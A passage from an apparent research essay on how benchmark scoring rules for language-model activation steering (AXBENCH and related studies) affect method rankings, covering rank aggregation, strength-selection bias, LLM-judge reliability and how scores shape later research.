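A benchmark can also rank methods on each measure and average the ranks, which avoids choosing units. With the Yang and colleagues data for the larger model, this produces an odd result. If only A-PSR and the two prompting methods compete, their ranks on concept, relevance and fluency add up as follows:

Simple Prompt Steering: 1 + 3 + 1 = 5

Prompt Steering: 3 + 1 + 2 = 6

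A-PSR: 2 + 2 + 3 = 7

The lowest total wins, so A-PSR comes last. When all eleven methods are ranked, the totals become 10 for Simple Prompt Steering, 12 for Prompt Steering and 9 for A-PSR, which now comes first even though none of the three methods' scores has changed. Most of the added methods fall between the two prompting methods on concept or relevance, so each prompting method drops several places on one measure, while A-PSR stays near the top on all three.

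A result in voting theory, Arrow's impossibility theorem, shows that no cleverer way of combining ranks can fully solve this. Here the measures act as voters and the methods as candidates. With three or more candidates, no rule for turning the voters' rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of rankings.
- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the overall ranking.
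- The order of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter decides every comparison.

The harmonic mean and the fixed penalty avoid the problem because they use each method's scores instead of its ranks. But someone then has to decide how a point of fluency compares with a point of relevance.

### How PCA overtakes CAA

Xenos and colleagues report a reversal that appears to be caused mainly by how steering strengths were chosen. It occurred in the emotion tests described earlier, which used 55 writing tasks for each of seven emotions. CAA uses the difference between average activations, and PCA uses the main directions in which the target's own activations vary. PCA's curve is well below CAA's on a plot of emotion against response quality, but PCA is ahead in the table of final scores, with an average gain over the unsteered models of 249%, against 236%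 for CAA.

The two presentations average in a different order. To draw a curve, the researchers take one strength, average the results over all seven emotions, and repeat this for the next strength. For the final score, they first find the best strength for each emotion among those that pass the quality gate described earlier, and then average these best results. In general:

Average over targets of (best score at any strength) ≥ best over strengths of (average score over targets)

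The two sides are equal if one strength is best for every target. Suppose a method scores 80 for fear at strength 0.4 and 80 for happiness at strength 0.8, but only 40 for each at the other emotion's best strength. Its averaged curve never rises above 60. A steadier method that scores 70 for both emotions at strength 0.6 has the better curve, but the first method wins, 80 to 70, if testers choose a separate strength for each emotion. Xenos and colleagues explain PCA's result this way, since its best strength varied more across emotions than CAA's.

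The reversal is real but fairly small. PCA's final score was higher than CAA's on Llama (64.7 against 58.6) and Qwen (63.1 against 61.9) but lower on Gemma (77.5 against 78.9). PCA had another advantage, because the researchers chose its number of directions separately for each emotion, while CAA's only setting is strength.

Work on why steering succeeds suggests that the best strength will often differ between targets. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) break the immediate effect of a steering vector into three factors: how sensitive the model's output is to movement along the vector, how readily the context allows the concept to appear, and how well the vector points toward the concept in that context. Across 50 concepts and four models, the effect was 95% smaller when the second factor was low. A strength that works where the concept fits the context may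 therefore have almost no effect elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues use one strength per method, and PCA is well behind in their tests. On Gemma-2-9B, PCA raised the harmonic mean by 0.10, while the difference of means raised it by 0.35. Xenos and colleagues chose a strength for each AXBENCH concept on the same model and found gains of about 0.36 for PCA and 0.31 for CAA, which is also a difference of means. The choice of strengths could explain the reversal, but the studies also used different judges, and PCA can use up to 32 directions in the second study but only one in the first.

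### Choosing the best strength on the scored prompts

Choosing a strength for each target from the same responses that supply the final score also makes that score too high, on average. Measured scores include some error from the choice of prompts and the judge's grading, and the strength with the highest measured score is likely to have a favourable error as well as a good true score. New prompts would not repeat the favourable error.

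The size of the bias depends on the number of strengths compared and the number of responses at each. Suppose a method is equally good at every strength, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. With ten responses per strength, the standard error is 0.8/√10 = 0.25. If the errors at eleven strengths were independent, the best score would exceed the true one by about 1.6 standard errors, or 0.40 points. With 5,000 responses at each of 14 strengths, the excess would be only about 0.02.

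These two cases roughly match the two studies. On AXBENCH, Xenos and colleagues chose among strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using ten instructions per concept. Yang and colleagues chose one strength for all 500 concepts, using ten responses per concept. Neighbouring strengths share some of their errors because they use the same prompts, so the real bias must be well below 0.40. But averaging over 50 concepts doesn't remove it, because the choice favours lucky results for every concept. AXBENCH's original procedure avoids the bias by choosing the strength on half the instructions and scoring it on the other half.

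The bias differs between methods, so it can change their rankings. Two methods in the study by Xenos and colleagues, SEA and Angular Steering, barely changed the text, yet their AXBENCH scores were 35% and 65% above the unsteered models'. Part of those gains may have come from picking whichever of several nearly identical settings scored highest by chance. Angular Steering rotates activations instead of adding a vector, and each chosen angle is a multiple of ten degrees between 0 and 350. If the search covered all 36 of these angles, Angular Steering had more opportunities to get a high score by chance than SEA, which had about eleven settings.

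The study's TruthfulQA results show that the choice of strength can be unstable. The researchers chose a strength separately on each of two folds, or parts of the data. For the six methods with a comparable strength setting, tested on three models, the two folds gave different strengths in 10 of 18 cases. For Linear-AcT on Gemma, one fold gave 0.4 and the other 1.0. The score may vary little with strength, in which case either choice would do, but small errors then decide which one is selected.

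Cross-validation reduces the bias by choosing settings on some folds and testing them on another. Xenos and colleagues report using it to choose settings for their 20-turn conversations on Qwen, where CAA did much better than PCA. Over the first three turns, 36% of CAA's replies contained the concept and were at least fairly fluent, compared with 9% of PCA's. PCA had led 0.49 to 0.41 in the single-reply AXBENCH test on the same model. PCA's conversational replies were all fluent but rarely contained the concept, perhaps because the procedure chose strengths that were too weak.

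This reversal can't be attributed entirely to the change in how strengths were chosen, because the conversation test also covered only five concepts, allowed longer replies and did not grade relevance after the first turn. Choosing strengths both ways on the same responses and publishing both rankings would give a clean comparison.

Tuning can change a ranking even without such bias. On the personality test with Llama, the study's own method, CCS, beat Linear-AcT by 83.1 to 82.9 when the researchers tuned CCS's two extra settings for each trait. With one default configuration for every target, CCS scored 80.1 and would have come second. On AXBENCH, CCS beat every competing activation method on all three models even with the default configuration.

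### Would another judge change the order?

To check their LLM judge, Xenos and colleagues asked 23 people to rate 296 AXBENCH responses from CCS, Linear-AcT, PCA, CAA and the unsteered model. The raters did not know which method had produced each response. All five ranked in the same order under the human and LLM scores. CCS scored 1.01 under both, and the next method, Linear-AcT, scored 0.50 under one and 0.66 under the other.

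People and the judge agreed much less on individual responses. The Spearman correlation between their grades was 0.548 for both concept and relevance, and 0.194 for fluency. People gave 77% of responses the top fluency grade, while the judge gave 59% a middle grade. The fluency correlation is low partly because people's grades varied little.

Each method's score averages about 59 responses, so random disagreements mostly cancel out and the ranking can stay the same. A judge who is equally strict with every method lowers all the scores without necessarily changing their order. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.15. CCS's lead is two to three times that, but the study could easily have missed a change in order between methods only 0.10 apart.

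The grader's strictness matters more for a hard limit. On average, people graded fluency 0.33 points higher than the judge did. A method that averages 1.4 from the judge might average about 1.7 from people, so it would fail a limit of 1.5 with the judge's grades and pass with people's. Replacing the judge could therefore change which methods qualify, even if their order under a harmonic mean stayed the same.

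The human ratings are a limited standard as well. Of the 296 responses, 202 had only one rater. When several people rated the same response, exact agreement ranged from 54.8% for concept to 71.1% for fluency. The raters were told to ignore formatting and the judge was not, so some of the disagreement between them may come from the wording of their instructions. The sample left out code, mathematics and punctuation concepts, so the judge remains untested on those.

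SteerScope uses AXBENCH's judge, and Yang and colleagues rely on the original check of it. In that study, five people each graded 30 responses. The correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades was 0.58, about the same as the correlation between different people's grades (0.57). The judge was thus about as good as another person, but two people would often disagree about a single response.

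### Other models, prompts and amounts of data

Some rankings are fairly stable across models. CCS came first among activation methods in all 12 combinations of model and test in its own study. In SteeringSafety, LAT had the best ratio for bias on all three sizes of Qwen, although DIM rose from last place to second.

In the tables from Yang and colleagues, ranking all 23 methods and the random control by their gain in harmonic mean produces similar orders on the two Gemma models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87. Much of that agreement comes from the difference between methods that work and methods that hardly do anything. Among the ten methods that gained more than 0.4 on both models, the correlation is 0.53.

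A-PSR ranks first on both models, but S-PSR rises from twelfth on the smaller model to fourth on the larger, and SSV, the supervised steering vector from AXBENCH, falls from eleventh to nineteenth. These shifts may be due to layer depth rather than model size. The researchers applied single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller one and 48% through the larger. S-PSR and SSV both act only at that layer, while A-PSR acts at every layer and so depends less on the choice.

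The order at the bottom of the table means little. On the larger model, the random control gained 0.027, ahead of Spherical Steering (0.022) and AUSteer (−0.012) and slightly behind ODESteer (0.037). A benchmark would do better to report such methods as tied than to rank them exactly.

A-PSR also stays first on both models when the prompts are in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompt Steering has the second-largest average gain in harmonic mean in those languages. In English, it is second on the larger model and third on the smaller one, where LoReFT is second. Yet a linear probe ranks first on the larger model by the official measure of transfer, which divides the gain in other languages by the gain in English. The probe gained only 0.21 in English, so gaining about 0.05 more in the other languages was enough to give it a ratio of 1.23. A-PSR's ratio is 0.96, although its gain in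 the other languages was more than four times the probe's.

The amount of training data can also reverse the order of the top two methods. With all 144 training examples per concept, A-PSR gains more than Prompt Steering on the larger model, 1.18 against 1.03. In a separate test with only 24 examples, A-PSR gains 0.91 and Prompt Steering gains 1.06. That test also used different prompts and less random text generation, but those differences barely affected Prompt Steering, which uses no training examples. LoRA's gain fell much further than A-PSR's, from 0.69 to 0.09. On this evidence, Prompt Steering is a better choice than A-PSR for a company with two dozen examples of the behaviour it wants, even if the company cares only about the harmonic mean.

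## Do scoring rules influence which methods are developed and used?

Benchmark scores may influence which steering method a company picks. They can also influence much earlier decisions, such as how developers tune a method and what researchers choose to work on. The evidence is strongest for tuning, where an experiment shows that changing the score changes the resulting model. Papers that followed AXBENCH suggest that it also influenced research. There is very little evidence about what companies deploy.

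### Training on the score

A benchmark that uses its score to choose each method's steering strength is already tuning methods to that score. Chang and colleagues went further and used their score to train a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward was the negative of the squared steering error, so responses closer to the requested text received higher rewards.

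Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on rewriting requests for 384 source texts, using only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality. Each request asked for a change in one attribute, and the target for the other was its original value. The test used 1,024 requests on 64 new texts. For comparison, they had the untrained model write 128 versions for each request and kept the one with the lowest steering error. They also trained two models, each on only one part of the error. The table shows averages, and lower is better in every column.

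| Training reward | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| None, best of 128 rewrites | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the steering error cut it by 60%, twice the reduction from picking the best of 128 rewrites. The trained model also needs only one attempt per request. Extra attempts lower the error slowly. In the larger test with four attributes, doubling the number of attempts never lowered the median error by more than 0.031.

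Training did not remove the side effects. Orthogonality, the share of a text's movement that goes sideways, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but its table lists that figure for the best of 128.) The comparison is a little unfair to the trained model because the untrained one returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text automatically gets a perfect orthogonality score. This copying disappeared after training. The sideways distance can't exceed the total error, so it averaged at most 0.119 after training.

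The other two rewards each improved what they measured but made something else worse. The model trained only on orthogonality scored almost perfectly on it, but its steering error was worse than with no training. An unchanged text has a miscalibration of 1, so this model's average of 1.463 means that some rewrites ended up further from the requested level than the source text was. Those rewrites must have moved in the wrong direction or far past the target, and orthogonality penalizes neither. The model trained only on miscalibration came closer to the requested amount of change, but its orthogonality more than doubled.

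Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both attributes at once, which the model had not seen in training. Before training, orthogonality was 0.216 for requests that follow the usual pattern (harder to read and more formal) and 0.330 for requests that go against it. Afterwards the figures were almost equal, at 0.322 and 0.317. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. But nearly 90% of the change in the gap came from scores getting worse on requests that follow the usual pattern, perhaps partly because the trained model edits more.

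This is good evidence that a score used as a reward influences the model, since only the reward differed between the three trained versions. But the evidence comes from one small model and two attributes that a formula can measure. The reward also did not depend on anything else about the text, so a rewrite that changed a fact would not have been penalized.

### What followed AXBENCH

It is harder to show that a score influences which methods researchers pursue, because we can't observe what they would have pursued over the past two years with a different benchmark. But we can look at how later papers use AXBENCH.

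In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a network that turns a plain-language request, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", into a steering vector. The best version also reads the steered model's activations, so the vector can depend on the user's question. They built the network on AXBENCH's code, trained it on about 16,000 AXBENCH steering requests and used the harmonic mean of the three grades as the final metric.

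For concepts from its training set, HyperSteer scored 0.742 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 1.091 on the 9-billion one, slightly above prompting's 0.731 and 1.075. For new concepts, it scored 0.608 and 0.934, below prompting's 0.762 and 1.091. The abstract's claim that HyperSteer performs on par with prompting therefore holds only for concepts it was trained on. Sun and colleagues leave off-target effects to future work, but suggest that steering fewer tokens might reduce them and raise the overall score.

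Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, start from AXBENCH's finding that prompting beats activation steering. Their method, FLAS, moves each activation in several small steps instead of one. If *h*ₖ is the activation after *k* steps and *c* is the description of the concept, the next step is:

*h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + (τ/N) × *v*(*h*ₖ, *k*τ/N, *c*)

Here N is the number of steps, usually three, and τ is the steering strength. The trained network *v* computes a direction from the current activation, so the path can bend and differ between tokens. If *v* depended only on the concept, the formula would reduce to ordinary activation steering, which adds a fixed vector.

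On new concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on the smaller Gemma and 1.113 on the larger. Jin and colleagues describe it as the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AXBENCH. It leads prompting by 0.253 on the smaller model but by only 0.022 on the larger. Their resampling on the smaller model suggests that the choice of 100 test concepts alone can move a score by about 0.04. They also took the prompting scores from earlier papers, drew their own test concepts because AXBENCH's list is not public, and allowed replies of up to 256 tokens, twice AXBENCH's limit. However, they used one steering strength for every concept, which is harder than tuning the strength for each.

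Yang and colleagues, who did not develop either method, later tested both with different concepts and prompts, and neither kept its lead over prompting. On the larger Gemma, both rank below Prompt Steering by harmonic mean.

FLAS adds some useful checks. Jin and colleagues plot the three grades separately at different strengths, test a Qwen model and measure how much the method slows generation. But they evaluate the replies only on AXBENCH's grades, which can miss factual errors. In one of their published examples, a user asks why people can see the stars in the countryside but not in the city, and the target concept is "numerical references or identifiers". The FLAS reply correctly blames light pollution, but adds that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky and that rural areas might show 75 stars, when people can see a few thousand under a dark sky.

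The judge gave this reply a harmonic mean of 1.20 and gave 0 to the prompted model's reply, which also blamed light pollution but contained no numbers. Jin and colleagues present the example as a success for FLAS because the reply includes numbers and keeps the scientific explanation. A test of factual accuracy would have counted the invented figures as damage.

Both methods learn to imitate example responses that contain the concept, and neither trains directly on the harmonic mean. However, Sun and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini both to create the example responses and to grade the results, so a method that learns to write like gpt-4o-mini may have an advantage with this judge.

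The score also influences design choices. Jin and colleagues removed or changed parts of FLAS one at a time and compared the harmonic means. The score fell from 1.015 to 0.837 with one step instead of three, and to 0.932 without a training term that pushes different concepts in different directions. These are sensible tests of whether a part improves steering, but a part that protected the model's medical knowledge would have looked useless because none of the three grades measures that knowledge.

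### The reply on sparse autoencoders

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) respond directly to AXBENCH's conclusion that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are not competitive. They argue that the problem was partly the choice of features, the components into which an SAE divides a model's activations. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but a feature that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept.

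For example, one feature responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing a sentence about primary schools. Amplifying another feature made the model write about hair, though the texts that activated that feature had little connection to hair. Arad and colleagues call the first an input feature and the second an output feature.

To find output features, they amplify each feature once while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then check whether the words most closely associated with the feature become more likely. The output score is the increase in:

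(1 − rank of the best-placed associated word / vocabulary size) × probability of that word

The test takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor and needs no examples of the concept. The table shows the effect on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma of keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The last two rows are AXBENCH's own figures.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
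|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by AXBENCH | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that SAE scores nearly tripled, but rerunning the method without their filter accounts for 29% of that increase at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. Compared with this unfiltered rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

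They suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because their instructions were different or because an LLM judge gives unstable results. Their judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while AXBENCH used gpt-4o-mini. They also averaged each grade over five responses before taking the harmonic mean. If AXBENCH took the harmonic mean first, as its description suggests, that probably explains part of the rise.

The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature fails the test. In a separate experiment on randomly chosen features, a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. If half of AXBENCH's concepts passed the stricter filter and the rest counted as zero, the layer 20 average would be 0.273, below the score without any filter. A developer who needs one specific concept can still benefit, because they can test in advance whether its feature is likely to work.

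The reply weakens AXBENCH's verdict on SAEs. The original score measured a whole procedure, including how it matched features to concepts, and choosing features better brought SAEs' scores much closer to ReFT-r1's. This doesn't show that the two methods are equal, because they were scored by different judges on different sets of concepts. The paper says that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20, but that method is LoRA, which scored 0.602, and the figure against ReFT-r1 is 86.7%. Prompting still scores about twice as high as filtered SAEs, so AXBENCH's finding that prompting outperforms SAEs stands.

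Low scores did not stop research on SAE steering either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features most strongly statistically associated with a behaviour is still not the best approach, and also considers related features. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, try to predict from an SAE's weights how strongly each feature needs steering. AXBENCH may have redirected some of this work toward feature selection, but researchers did not simply switch to the top-ranked method.

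### How much of this is due to the scoring rule?

The papers show that AXBENCH supplied data, code, a metric and a result to beat, but not that the harmonic mean itself mattered. In the recount of Yang and colleagues' results, a linear penalty with λ = 1 ranked methods almost exactly as the harmonic mean did, so researchers using that penalty would probably have pursued much the same methods.

The choice of what to measure probably matters more than the formula. In Yang and colleagues' tests, A-PSR beat prompting on AXBENCH's score but did more damage across the wider range of side effects. This could be because researchers spent two years improving the three grades, or because strong steering tends to do damage. To find out which, someone would have to develop methods against a broader score and see whether the extra damage shrinks. Yang and colleagues urge researchers to work in that direction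 by focusing on reducing unintended effects.

### Do scores reach deployed products?

None of these studies documents a company choosing a steering method because of a benchmark score. But they don't examine what companies deploy, so scores could still influence those choices. Companies might also choose a method for other reasons.

Access to the model is the simplest constraint on which methods people use. Activation steering requires access to a model's internals, which Sun and colleagues list as a limitation that prompting does not have. A company that rents a model through an online service can usually write prompts and sometimes fine-tune the model, but it can't add vectors to the activations. If it can't fine-tune either, it has to use prompting, even if prompting ranks last on every benchmark.

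Time and computation matter too, though they don't always favour prompting. On the larger Gemma, FLAS increased the time per generated token from 57.2 to 79.5 milliseconds, which adds almost three seconds to a reply of 128 tokens. HyperSteer barely changed the time per token but more than tripled the time the model took to process the prompt. Simpler methods need much less extra computation. *On representation steering* estimates that a small trained adaptor at one layer adds about 0.003%. AXBENCH's version of prompting also needs extra computation, because a second language model has to write a prompt for each concept.

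Prompts are also easy to use. An employee can read a prompt, change a word and try again. Khan and colleagues point out that developers using an SAE currently have to test a range of strengths for each feature. FLAS and HyperSteer avoid much of this work by accepting a description in plain language, but someone first has to train a separate network for each model.

Some reasons favour activation steering over prompting. Sun and colleagues look beyond prompting because users can try to talk a model out of its instructions and models can forget them. Another reason is interpretability. Wu and colleagues built AXBENCH to test how well methods detect concepts inside a model and how well they steer it. A company that wants to monitor a model's activations might accept a lower steering score from a method that can do both.

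Prompting is more accessible and easier to use, and AXBENCH's original ranking also favoured it. So even if nearly every company used prompting, that would be little evidence that the ranking influenced them. It would be more informative if a company that could modify its model and afford either method switched after a new score appeared.

### The case for one headline score

A single score gives researchers a common target. Before AXBENCH, someone with a new steering method could choose the concepts, the model and the methods to compare against. With a shared score, Jin and colleagues could compare FLAS with a dozen earlier results, and Arad and colleagues could challenge a specific number. Progress is also easy to see. At the later layer of the smaller Gemma, for concepts used in training, the best score for an activation method rose from 0.509 in the original paper to 0.742 with HyperSteer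 and 1.025 with FLAS. The aim of beating a simple prompt also discourages complicated methods that do no better than a sentence of instructions.

The averages in the steering table on Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* page are not fully comparable. HyperSteer ranks first with 0.917 and prompting second with 0.894, but HyperSteer's average covers only two of AXBENCH's four tasks, while prompting's covers all four. On the two tasks they share, prompting averages 0.903, which cuts HyperSteer's lead from 0.023 to about 0.014. HyperSteer's results are also for concepts it was trained on, and prompting clearly outperforms it on new ones. The same table lists the filtered SAEs at 0.508, although a different judge graded them on a selected set of concepts.

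The more serious objection is that researchers improve what the headline score measures. Chang and colleagues' model trained on orthogonality is an extreme example, and the FLAS reply with 75 stars is a more ordinary one. Adding accuracy to the headline score would help reduce invented facts, but developers could still neglect whatever the new score left out.

Collecting the responses along with the scores is part of the remedy. Researchers can submit new methods to the leaderboard by proposing a change to the page. If they also had to submit the steered responses, the leaderboard's maintainers could grade every method with the same judge and the same order of averaging. The maintainers could also check old responses for invented facts or bad advice that nobody had thought to look for when the method was developed.
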